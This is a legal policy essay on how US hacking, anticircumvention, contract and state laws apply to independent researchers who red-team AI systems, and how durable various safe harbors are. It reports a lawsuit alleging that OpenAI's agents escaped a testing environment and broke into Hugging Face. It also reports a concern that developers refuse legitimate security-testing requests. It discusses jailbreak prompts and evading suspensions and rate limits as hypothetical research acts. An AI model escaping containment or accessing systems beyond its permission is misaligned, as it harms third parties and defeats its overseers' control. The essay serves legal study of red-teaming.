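# Legal protection for researchers who test AI systems, and how durable each form of it is

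## Which laws reach people who test AI systems, and what makes a protection durable

In AI, an independent researcher is someone who tests a system without working for its developer. Some of this testing is measurement, such as asking a chatbot the same question a thousand times and counting how the answers vary. Some is adversarial testing, or red teaming, in which the tester tries to make the system fail or produce harmful output to find its weaknesses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) put the number of people willing to evaluate AI risks from outside in the thousands, far more than developers employ or hire to do it.

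Many people who test AI systems work without the developer's clear permission, and in the United States four kinds of law can apply to them. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal hacking law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Contract law lets a company enforce its terms of use. States also have their own hacking laws. Congress wrote the two federal laws in the 1980s and 1990s, long before today's AI systems, so applying them to AI testing involves a good deal of guesswork.

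The legal danger to researchers is easy to overstate, because the lawsuits that have applied these laws to AI systems so far have mostly been between companies. The best-documented harms to researchers are lost accounts and research they decided not to do. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) collected reports of both from people in the field. They acknowledge that their sample is skewed because they heard from people who had chosen to do the research, not from those whom the legal risk had deterred. They also describe an episode closer to a legal threat, in which OpenAI responded to The New York Times's copyright lawsuit by claiming in court that the newspaper's own probing of ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

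### The federal hacking law

Congress passed the first version of the CFAA in 1984 and the act that gave it its name in 1986. The law originally covered government computers and those holding national security or financial data. A 1996 amendment extended it to every "protected computer", which includes any machine used in or affecting interstate commerce, and therefore any server behind a commercial chatbot. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) already warned that testing the security of any system in operation might violate the CFAA.

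Berris (2023), in *Cybercrime and the Law*, a primer for Congress, counts seven categories of conduct prohibited by the CFAA. Two matter most here. One, in subsection (a)(2) of the U.S. Code text, is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding one's authorization, and thereby obtaining information. Authorization means permission to use the computer, and the main dispute in CFAA cases is who gives it and how. The Supreme Court narrowed the "exceeding" half of the offense in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. A first offense carries up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the person acted for commercial advantage or private gain, if the act furthered another crime or a tort, or if the information was worth more than $5,000, and to ten years after an earlier conviction.

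Subsection (a)(5)(A) does not require unauthorized access. It covers anyone who knowingly sends a program, code or command and thereby intentionally causes unauthorized damage to a protected computer. Damage is defined very broadly as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), which came out of an expert workshop, singled out this provision because many attacks on AI systems involve no break-in. The maximum sentence for a first offense is ten years if the offense causes at least $5,000 of loss within a year or another listed harm, such as a threat to public safety. Otherwise, the maximum is usually one year.

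Subsection (g) also lets private parties sue for compensation and an injunction if they suffer damage or loss from a violation and the conduct involved one of five listed harms. Four of these concern medical care, physical injury, public health or safety, and certain government computers. A company would normally plead the fifth, a loss of at least $5,000 within one year, for which it can recover only economic damages.

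That threshold is easier to meet than it looks, because "loss" includes the cost of responding to the offense and assessing the damage. In Amazon's suit against Perplexity, which makes an AI shopping assistant, the trial judge accepted that Amazon had passed $5,000, partly through the hours its employees spent building tools to block the assistant. On August 4, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, threw out the resulting injunction for a different reason and left the question of loss open (FindLaw, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*). An AI developer that had a few engineers investigate a suspicious account for a week could probably meet the threshold the same way.

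The judges overturned the injunction because they concluded that the customer was the one "accessing" Amazon, with the assistant as a tool. The assistant ran on the customer's computer, and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The ruling helps companies that make such tools, at least when traffic passes through the user's machine, a condition that Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses. It helps an independent researcher much less, because the researcher is the user and therefore the one accessing the site. A researcher could still cite the judges' stated reluctance to turn ordinary users into criminals and their decision to resolve doubts about the statute's meaning against liability.

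### The ban on breaking digital locks

Section 1201 prohibits circumvention, which means bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Computer programs are copyrighted works, so the ban covers locks on software as well as locks on films. The chapter, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, has a separate ban on tools. Nobody may make, offer to the public, provide or "otherwise traffic in" a technology that meets any one of three tests: it is primarily designed for circumvention, it has little commercially significant use apart from circumvention, or the supplier knowingly markets it for circumvention.

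Anyone injured by a violation may sue. The plaintiff can claim either actual damages plus the violator's profits, or statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention or each device, without proving the amount of the loss. The court may also award attorney's fees and issue an injunction. If the violator proves that it had no reason to know the act was illegal, the court may reduce the damages to zero, and must do so if the violator is a nonprofit educational institution.

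Criminal liability is much narrower. It requires a willful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A first offense carries up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine, and both maximums double for a later offense. Nonprofit educational institutions are exempt, but the exemption does not mention their employees, so a professor could not simply claim the university's immunity. Most academic testers would have to rely on their lack of a profit motive.

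The triennial rulemaking provides temporary relief. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress adopts exemptions recommended by the Register of Copyrights. These exemptions lift only the ban on the act of circumvention, so they give a researcher no defense in a suit over distributing a circumvention tool.

Courts are still working out what counts as a technological measure controlling access to an online service. In December 2025 Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, dismissed a publisher's claim that OpenAI had ignored instructions telling bots to stay off the publisher's websites. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025), the publisher had not shown that such instructions were a technological measure. On July 31, 2026, a court in the same district reached the opposite result in a case about a stronger barrier. Reddit had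 sued Perplexity and SerpApi, a maker of scraping tools, for getting past the puzzles and bot detection that keep automated systems out of Google's search results. The defendants objected that any human could read the same pages. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court compared the system to a house door that recognizes faces and opens only for residents, and let the claims continue.

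In the Reddit ruling, the court also refused to limit suits to copyright owners, so more parties could sue researchers. It left undecided whether circumvention must be connected to copyright infringement, a point on which appeals courts disagree. A researcher who copies nothing unlawfully has a strong defense if that connection is required, but harmless purposes count for much less if it isn't. The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, where it takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, and other courts are free to disagree.

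### Contracts and state hacking laws

Terms of use are the first source of legal exposure that researchers run into. Longpre and colleagues found in early 2024 that most large developers' terms prohibited the activities that make up adversarial testing, such as getting around a model's safety restrictions or eliciting hateful output. Breaking these terms is a breach of contract, not a crime, and a company would normally have to show its financial losses before collecting much. But a contract claim doesn't require a break-in, a bypassed lock or $5,000 in losses, and the company can close the account without going to court. In a footnote to its Amazon opinion, the Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

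State hacking laws partly overlap with the CFAA. California's law, section 502 of the Penal Code, dates from 1987 and applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access one. It allows both prosecution and private suits. Amazon argued that the state law defines access more broadly than the CFAA does and does not require the defendant to obtain information. The judges thought Amazon might be right about the broader definition, but decided that on these facts the state claim failed along with the federal one.

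A newer case would apply section 502 to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. On September 29, 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco after OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The complaint describes hundreds of agents running out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls the suit meritless. The nonprofit also relies on a California statute, in force since January, under which a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue that it caused the harm autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The word "used" should worry researchers, because someone who sets an automated agent to probe a chatbot could face the same argument if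 the agent enters a system nobody meant to test.

### Why most protections cover security flaws only

Security research means looking for flaws that let someone enter, damage or misuse a computer system. Trustworthiness research means testing an AI system for other harms, such as bias, false statements or output that infringes copyright. Suppose one researcher tests whether a chatbot will leak another customer's records, and a second tests whether it scores the same job application differently when the name changes. Their prompts may be very similar, but the first researcher has far more legal protection because leaking records is a security flaw.

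The difference is largely historical. Security researchers spent years lobbying for protection, and the protections they won are written for security work. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists the main results: exemptions for security research under Section 1201, a Justice Department policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the CFAA, and a 2015 statute that shields organizations sharing cybersecurity information. Each instrument words good faith differently, but the condition is that the work aims to find or fix flaws and avoids harm. The Justice Department requires the purpose to be testing, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability", which does not obviously cover a finding that a chatbot is prejudiced.

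Company promises have tended to draw the same distinction. A safe harbor is a rule or promise that people will not be held liable or punished for conduct that meets stated conditions, and several AI developers offer one to people who report security flaws, such as a way into other users' accounts. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief on seven leading developers, found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for such protection in March 2024. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) still proposed safe harbors that would protect against both lawsuits and account suspensions.

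The boundary is blurry. If a prompt gets a model to write working malware, the model's owner might well call that misuse of a computer system, while the tester could claim to be doing security research. Relying on that label is risky because a prosecutor, a judge or the company will decide afterwards whether it applies, and they may disagree.

### One researcher, five acts

Suppose that a university researcher wants to find out whether a commercial chatbot gives biased answers. The researcher has no agreement with the developer and earns nothing from the project beyond a salary. The project involves five acts:

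- (a) The researcher uses jailbreak prompts, inputs written to get around a model's restrictions, to measure biased answers that the chatbot would normally withhold.
- (b) The developer suspends the account, and the researcher opens a second one.
- (c) The researcher exceeds the rate limit, the developer's cap on requests within a given time.
- (d) The researcher breaks the encryption on the developer's downloaded application to inspect its content filter.
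- (e) The researcher publishes the method and the code.

| Act | CFAA | Section 1201 | Terms of use | State hacking law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Jailbreak prompts | Disputed | Unlikely | Usually a breach | Disputed |
| (b) Second account | Serious risk | Unlikely | Usually a breach | Serious risk |
| (c) Rate limit | Possible, mainly if the service suffers | Disputed | Usually a breach | Possible |
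| (d) Encryption | Weak | Serious risk | Often a breach | Weak |
| (e) Publication | Weak | Serious risk for code that breaks the encryption | Depends on the terms | Weak |

In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, the law professor Kilovaty (2024) argues that act (a) is a federal crime. A model's restrictions are code that separates permitted from forbidden output, so knowingly bypassing them resembles tricking a database into revealing restricted records, which is illegal. In Kilovaty's view, the text the model then generates is "information" even if it was not stored beforehand, and a carefully engineered prompt is evidence of intent. Kilovaty also raises a difficulty, borrowed from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, that bypassing code should count only when the code is a real barrier and not a mere speed bump. Many content restrictions look more like speed bumps. I think a bigger problem is that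 the researcher has an account and is already talking to the model with permission. A jailbreak changes the model's output without obviously letting the researcher into any new part of the computer.

Companies have begun to plead a similar theory. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs a medical AI platform, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, under the CFAA, the DMCA and contract law over dozens of prompts that it said were meant to extract trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reports that Pathway had also allegedly posed as a medical provider to gain access, a more conventional kind of trespass. OpenEvidence dropped the case that October, after another company bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) notes that it did so without prejudice, so it kept the right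 to sue again. A similar suit against a second competitor ended in a settlement, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reported in November. Companies have much less reason to sue a professor measuring bias than a business rival, but they could bring the same claims against either.

The CFAA looks most dangerous for act (b). According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that a platform can revoke a third party's access, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter is access without authorization. An automated suspension notice is vaguer than a lawyer's letter, but the researcher still learns from it that the developer has withdrawn permission, so opening a second account looks like a decision to ignore that. False details on the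 new account would add to the legal risk. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) warns that research involving false representations, including false information fed to a model, can also raise problems under fraud statutes.

For act (c), the CFAA's damage provision would apply if the extra requests made the service unavailable to other people and the researcher intended that result. That intent would be hard to prove against someone collecting data. Section 1201 is less settled. The Copyright Office took the view in 2024 that jailbreak prompts, replacement accounts and bypassed rate limits do not by themselves violate it. The Reddit decision, which internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* also summarizes, is hard to square with that view because the barrier there was also meant to stop automated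 use at scale. A judge could distinguish the two on the ground that bot detection shuts a visitor out while a rate limit only makes the visitor wait, but not every judge may find that persuasive.

With act (d), the hacking claim is instead the weak one, because the application is on the researcher's own computer. The Section 1201 claim is stronger, because encryption is a standard example of an access control and research into bias falls outside the exemptions for security research. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expects that Section 1201 still prohibits breaking encryption for purposes other than security.

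The ban on tools is relevant to act (e). Code that only sends prompts is probably safe if prompting is not circumvention. Code that breaks the application's encryption is riskier, since that may be all it does. A written description of the method is harder to treat as a "technology" or "device", and the statute bars courts from imposing a prior restraint on speech that the First Amendment protects. The researcher might therefore be fairly safe publishing the paper but still get into legal trouble over the accompanying code.

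### Five questions about durability

A protection that covers all five acts today is of limited use if it can disappear next year. Durability is how well a protection survives expiry, a change of government, a court challenge or withdrawal, and five questions help assess it.

1. Who can end the protection, and by what procedure? Repealing a statute takes another act of Congress. A department can rewrite its internal guidance by itself, and a company can edit its own policy page in an afternoon.
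2. Does it expire by itself? An exemption from the triennial rulemaking does, after three years, even if nobody opposes it.
3. Does it bind courts and private plaintiffs? Guidance to federal prosecutors does not stop a company from suing. A company's promise has the opposite gap: it can waive the company's own claims, but it cannot stop a prosecutor.
4. Has it lapsed or narrowed in practice? Formal strength and actual history can differ. A temporary exemption with a long record of renewal may turn out to be safer than a supposedly permanent policy that officials keep revising.
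5. Does it still cover past work after withdrawal? Researchers cannot undo a test that they ran in reliance on a protection, so this question matters even to someone who stops the moment the rules change.

Whether a protection still covers past conduct after it ends depends on how it works. An exemption under Section 1201 suspends the prohibition itself, so breaking a digital lock while the exemption was in force should not create liability when it ends. Guidance against bringing charges leaves the offense in place. If the guidance is withdrawn, a prosecutor can pursue earlier conduct, and the only firm limit is the statute of limitations.

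| | Criminal charges | Private suits |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA | 5 years from the offense | 2 years from the act or from discovery of the damage |
| Section 1201 | 5 years | 3 years after the claim accrues |

The five-year limit for CFAA crimes comes from the general federal rule in the U.S. Code's *Offenses not capital*, which applies unless another law provides otherwise. Some offenses have longer limits, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Length of Limitations Period*. Section 1201 has its own five-year limit for prosecutions, but its three-year limit for private suits comes from the U.S. Code's *Limitations on actions*, which covers copyright law generally. For private CFAA suits, Goodwin's *Key Issues in Computer Fraud and Abuse* (2018) cites an appeals court's warning that a plaintiff who needs more than two years after discovering a violation to identify the culprit may be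 too late.

Suppose the researcher carries out acts (a) to (d) on March 1, 2027, and publishes a year later. A private CFAA suit would normally have to begin by March 2029, but if the developer first discovers damage by reading the paper, it could have until March 2030. A suit over the broken encryption could be filed until at least March 2030, and one over the published code until at least March 2031. Federal prosecutors could bring CFAA charges over the original tests until March 2032. Any five-year period includes at least one presidential inauguration, so a researcher who relies on the Justice Department's restraint is relying partly on officials who have not yet taken office.

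## Safe harbors in federal statutes

Congress could end researchers' dependence on future officials by writing a safe harbor into law. Section 1201 has had exceptions for some kinds of research since 1998. They have no end date, but they cover very little of what independent AI researchers do.

### Permanent exceptions to the ban on breaking locks

Section 1201 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code has three exceptions that a tester might try to use: subsection (f) for reverse engineering, (g) for encryption research and (j) for security testing. The natural test case is a university researcher who breaks the encryption on a chatbot application to inspect its content filter for bias.

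Reverse engineering means taking a finished program apart to learn how it works. Courts accept some of it as fair use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering*. But fair use is a defense to copyright infringement, and it does not clearly excuse breaking a digital lock. Subsection (f) does excuse it, on four conditions:

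- The person has lawfully obtained the right to use a copy of the program.
- The sole purpose is to identify what an independently created program needs in order to exchange information with other programs and use it.
- That information was not already readily available to the person.
- The analysis does not infringe copyright.

Exception (f) is the most open of the three to outsiders, because it requires no permission and lets people build and share tools for making programs work together. The researcher in act (d), however, wants to know how a filter treats people. A lawyer could argue that the researcher's own testing software has to exchange information with the application. That argument would be hard to win because of the word "sole", since the connection would only be a step toward measuring bias. The researcher might also fail the first condition if the developer's terms end the right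 to use the application when the developer suspends the account.

Subsection (g) covers people who look for flaws in encryption applied to copyrighted works, to advance knowledge of encryption or help develop encryption products. They must have obtained their copy of the published work lawfully and made "a good faith effort to obtain authorization" before breaking the encryption. Breaking it must be necessary for the research and must not infringe copyright or violate other laws, including the CFAA.

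The text requires only an effort to get permission, so a researcher can still qualify after the developer refuses or ignores the request. But asking warns the developer, which then has time to suspend the account, change the software or send a legal threat. A written refusal could also become evidence in a CFAA suit over work on the developer's servers, since it would show that the researcher knew they didn't have permission.

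Judges must then consider how the researcher spread the results, whether the researcher has suitable training, experience or employment, and whether and when the copyright owner received the findings. A 2002 slide on the website of USENIX, a computing association, summarized the question of qualifications as "Ph.D., job?", and hobbyists have reason to worry about it. The university researcher would do well on that factor but does not meet the definition, because (g) covers only people who study the encryption itself, and in act (d) the researcher gets past the encryption only to reach the filter.

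Congress ordered a review of subsection (g), with a report due within a year of the law's enactment. The U.S. Copyright Office noted in the report that the ban on circumvention would not take effect until October 28, 2000, two years after enactment, so officials were mostly assessing an exception to a ban that was not yet in force.

Subsection (j), the exemption that seems closest to red teaming, permits circumvention during "security testing". It defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, "with the authorization of the owner or operator" of the computer. Someone who tests a hosted chatbot without the developer's agreement does not have that authorization.

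Permission would not make subsection (j) much more useful. Section 1201 defines circumvention as bypassing a technological measure "without the authority of the copyright owner", and an AI developer usually owns the copyright in its software and operates the service. If the developer agrees to the test, there is probably no circumvention to excuse, and if it refuses, (j) does not apply. The exception matters mainly when the copyright owner and the operator are different parties, for example when a hospital invites someone to test its network and the company that wrote the software objects.

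The wording of (j) is more favorable to someone who works on a downloaded application, because the researcher owns the computer and can give the authorization. A person who decrypted the application to check whether it leaked users' conversations would have a reasonable argument under (j). The researcher in act (d), who was looking for bias, would not have that argument because bias is not a security flaw.

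| | (f) Reverse engineering | (g) Encryption research | (j) Security testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Making programs work together | Finding flaws in encryption | Finding or fixing security flaws |
| Permission | Not needed | Researcher must try to get it | Needed from the computer's owner or operator |
| Lost if the act violates the CFAA | Not expressly | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing tools | Allowed for the same purpose | Only with collaborators or people checking the work | Allowed, with a proviso |
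| Covers act (d) | Very unlikely | No | No |

Subsection (j) protects the other acts in the running case no better. Acts (a) to (c) take place on the developer's servers, so if a court treated them as circumvention, the researcher would lack both the permission and the purpose that (j) requires. For act (e), the rules on tools protect only those made for one of the permitted purposes. The proviso in (j) also withdraws protection from any tool that "otherwise" violates the ban on tools, which leaves its scope unclear. The same sentence contains two drafting errors, which the official code notes in footnotes and Congress has never corrected.

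Subsections (g) and (j) are less permanent than they look because they are tied to the CFAA. A court that reads the CFAA broadly also narrows both exceptions, even if Section 1201 stays the same. Government work is much better protected. Under subsection (e), none of Section 1201, including the ban on tools, applies to lawfully authorized investigative, protective, information security or intelligence work by officials and government contractors. A university laboratory under a federal contract might therefore be free to do work that it could not do on its own initiative.

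The three research exceptions have been law for 28 years, but that is weak evidence that Congress protects researchers well. So few people can use the exceptions that copyright owners have had little reason to attack them.

### A strong shield with an end date

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects organizations and individuals that exchange information about cyber threats, and its wording is about as strong as legal protection gets. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), "no cause of action shall lie or be maintained in any court" against a private entity for monitoring or sharing that follows the act's rules, and courts must promptly dismiss any such suit.

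The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* sets out the main conditions. A private entity may monitor its own systems, or someone else's with written consent. It may share threat information for a cybersecurity purpose with other organizations or the federal government. Before sharing, it must remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat, and it must protect the information against unauthorized access. Information sent to the federal government qualifies for protection only if it also goes through the channels the act prescribes.

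The act therefore protects someone who reports a flaw, but not someone who searches another company's system for one without consent. The reported flaw must also concern security. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) includes security vulnerabilities among the "cyber threat indicators" that people may share, and defines a vulnerability as anything that could help defeat a security control, meaning a control that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. A filter that stops a chatbot from revealing another customer's records might count as one, but a filter that blocks prejudiced answers probably would not, so the researcher in the running case could not rely on the act when reporting bias.

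The act's protection could even work against testers. It covers sharing threat indicators, which include "malicious reconnaissance", meaning probing a system for vulnerabilities in a way associated with a known or suspected threat. Two AI developers could be protected on that basis when they exchange details of a suspicious account, even if it belongs to a tester. This risk is limited because merely breaking a consumer product's terms of service does not count as a cybersecurity threat.

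Congress gave the act a ten-year term, and it expired during the government shutdown in autumn 2025. Since then, Congress has renewed it for short periods at a time.

| Law | Date | New end date | Lapse beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original act | December 18, 2015 | September 30, 2025 | None |
| Public Law 119-37 | November 12, 2025 | January 30, 2026 | About six weeks |
| Public Law 119-75 | February 3, 2026 | September 30, 2026 | A few days |
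| Stopgap funding law | September 2026 | December 11, 2026 | None reported |

Congress has renewed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 three times, each time in a spending bill. The first renewal was in 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 119-37*, 2025), and the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) gives the end date it set. The second extended the act through September 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026), and the third was a temporary extension in a stopgap bill (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). In an August draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), the clause on the act comes directly after extensions of customs fees.

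In early December 2026 the act was still in force but was due to expire in less than a week. As of November 30, Congress had not passed another funding extension (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The House version of the annual defense bill would renew the act for ten years, but the Senate version would not, according to Starks (2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

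Hardly anyone opposes the act itself. Thirty-five business groups signed a letter asking for the ten-year renewal, and senior cyber officials in the Trump administration have pressed for a straightforward extension. The obstacle is Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul will not support a long renewal without an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. An end date thus removes much of a statute's usual durability, because one well-placed opponent can endanger the law by preventing a vote on renewal, whereas repealing a permanent law takes majorities.

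The harm from the lapses is hard to measure. In November 2025, Cybersecurity Dive reported fears that nervous companies were giving the government less information. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) quotes an executive at a security firm who said that some organizations had stopped sharing entirely until the protection returned. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had seen little change among those already sharing, but thought the uncertainty might have put off newcomers. Daniel wants the act renewed and had good reason to describe a collapse, which makes his account more convincing. The possible effect on newcomers is discouraging for AI research, where many independent testers are new to the work and have no legal department.

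The act has one clause that a research safe harbor should copy. The clause, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Effective Period* (2026), keeps the act's provisions in force for authorized actions that took place before it expired. A company that shared information in August 2025 therefore kept its protection through the lapse, while one that shared in October depended on a retroactive renewal. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* confirms that the February 2026 law was retroactive, which protected companies that had shared information during the lapse but did not help those that had stopped sharing.

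### Bills that would go further

Congress does not appear to have enacted a safe harbor for AI research. After the copyright ruling of 2024, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrote that good-faith AI research still lacked a clear one, and suggested using the coming renewal of the 2015 act to work on protections for AI evaluation and information sharing. But the first renewal changed only the act's end date, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* explains, and so did the second.

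Three longer-term bills were pending in Congress when Roll Call reviewed them in October 2026. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on Paul's committee, had introduced two that would extend the act through fiscal 2035. One would make no other changes, and the other would also rename the act and cover the lapse retroactively. In the House, Andrew Garbarino's bill would extend the act through 2035 with selected changes. It won a unanimous committee vote in 2025 but has not reached the floor. These bills concern the exchange of threat information, so even if one passed, a researcher would still need another defense for the testing itself.

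The best-known attempt to amend the CFAA is Aaron's Law, named after Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist who died by suicide in January 2013 while facing federal charges for downloading academic articles in bulk. Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Ron Wyden introduced the bill that June and again in 2015, but it never got out of committee. It would have removed "exceeding authorized access" from the unauthorized-access offense. The remaining offense would have covered only people who knowingly get around a technical or physical barrier designed to keep unauthorized people out, and who thereby obtain information they have no authorization to obtain.

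Aaron's Law did not mention research, but it would have helped researchers by preventing a breach of terms of use from supporting a hacking charge by itself. The bill would still have left the hardest parts of the running case open. In act (a), lawyers could have argued over whether a content filter is a barrier that keeps people out. In act (b), the developer could have said that the suspension was such a barrier and that the second account got around it. The bill also had no good-faith test, so a researcher who bypassed a barrier would have had no more protection than a thief.

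### Would a new statute be worth the effort?

New America's *Cybersecurity Research Shouldn't Be A Crime* argues for changing the law itself. The CFAA and the DMCA both penalize methods that security testing depends on, and neither contains a general, permanent exemption that clearly protects good-faith work. Only Congress can fix that for everyone at once. A statute can stop private lawsuits, as the 2015 act does, and override state law, which Wiley Rein notes the act also does. A statute with no end date stays in force when the president changes, unless Congress repeals it.

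To help the researcher in the running case, Congress would have to depart from subsection (j) by dropping the owner's permission as a condition, including harms other than security flaws, and protecting the same conduct under the CFAA instead of withdrawing protection whenever the CFAA applies. The developer could still close the researcher's account, because barring a lawsuit does not oblige a company to keep serving someone. Protecting access would require a separate rule.

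Legislation is slow. Security researchers lobbied for years to get the protections they have, and Aaron's Law never passed. Congress can move faster on a narrow, popular problem, as it did in 2014 when it made it legal again for people to unlock their phones. A safe harbor for people who deliberately provoke AI systems into bad behavior would be harder to pass. The delay is a serious problem for anyone testing now, so weaker protections are worth having in the meantime. But a permanent statute, once passed, would be hard to repeal for the same reason.

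Critics can also point out that statutory definitions become outdated. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the act does not specifically address AI, and raises the option of more general language that could accommodate new technology. General language seems to last longer. Daniel, who favors an update, told Roll Call that one could argue the existing definitions already cover much of what AI requires. Subsection (g) is much harder to extend because it focuses narrowly on encryption applied to copyrighted works. A research safe harbor could avoid this problem by describing the conduct and the harm without naming a technology.

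Updating the 2015 act could also create risks for researchers. Daniel would like its definitions to cover distillation attacks, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a competing model. Both these attackers and researchers measuring bias may send enormous numbers of automated queries. Unless the drafters distinguished between them by purpose, the change could make it easier for companies to report researchers as threats. Giving the act an end date doesn't ensure that Congress will update it, either. The deadlines were supposed to give Congress a reason to revisit the act, but the first two renewals changed only the date.

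A more serious worry is that criminals would misuse a research exception. Anyone caught inside a system can claim to have been testing it, and a prosecutor might struggle to prove otherwise. Conditions that a criminal would find hard to meet would address this. Subsections (g) and (j) already direct judges to consider what the person did with the findings, including whether the developer received them. Congress could turn that into a duty to report serious flaws within a set time, make the defendant prove compliance, and exclude anyone who keeps other people's data or demands payment for silence. Requiring credentials would work less well, because it would exclude capable amateurs and do nothing about dishonest professionals.

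A safe harbor needs different conditions for careless researchers, especially those who use automated agents. Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026), in *EFF to Lawmakers*, argue that stronger isolation and monitoring could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face breach by OpenAI's agents. A statute could require the same precautions of an independent researcher whose agents probe a live service. Someone who left hundreds of agents running unmonitored over a weekend would lose the protection, but a professor who sent a thousand prompts with a hand-written script could easily comply.

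## State and foreign statutes

State legislatures have moved faster than Congress on AI, but their new laws do little for researchers. In August 2026 Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for people who report security flaws, reviewed ten bills from seven states on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* found no safe harbor for good-faith research in any of them, including the four that had become law in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut.

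The bills put duties on large developers and create no new offense for anyone who tests a model, so they do not threaten researchers directly either. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, explains that the California, New York and Illinois laws make developers report certain safety incidents to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish the safety standards they follow.

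Disclose.io worries that a legal duty to guard against AI-assisted cyberattacks could give developers one more reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, even from someone with permission to test the system. These laws concern disasters. California's formula, which several states share, requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and no ordinary security test comes close. Disclose.io accepts this but replies that developers have to control the capability that could cause such a disaster, and testers use the same capability to find small flaws. The argument is plausible, though Disclose.io presents it as an inference and acknowledges that developers refused such requests before any of these bills existed.

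The review mainly covers people who use a model to test another system. The effect could be worse for someone who tests the model itself, because their jailbreak prompts may look exactly like the misuse the developer has told the state it will prevent.

### Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack

The bills describe the danger differently. A Michigan bill covers any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and makes no exception for authorized work. The California wording covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. That excludes a test run by a person, but it might include an automated scanner that works through an authorized job overnight.

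Connecticut uses California's formula and adds a better definition of "cyberattack", which is getting into a computer or network without permission, or beyond the permission given, and so impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. If a hospital hires someone to attack its own network with the help of an AI model, the work is not a cyberattack under Connecticut law, even if a server crashes. Disclose.io recommends this wording to other states.

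A definition protects researchers less than a safe harbor does. Connecticut's definition only excludes authorized tests from the dangers that a developer must plan for. The developer can still refuse a tester's requests, close the tester's account or sue. A safe harbor would forbid at least one of those responses.

The definition helps independent researchers even less, because they usually have no authorization from the developer. It also raises the same dispute as the CFAA over who grants authorization. If the university researcher in the running case opened a second account after a suspension, the developer would say the researcher had no authorization.

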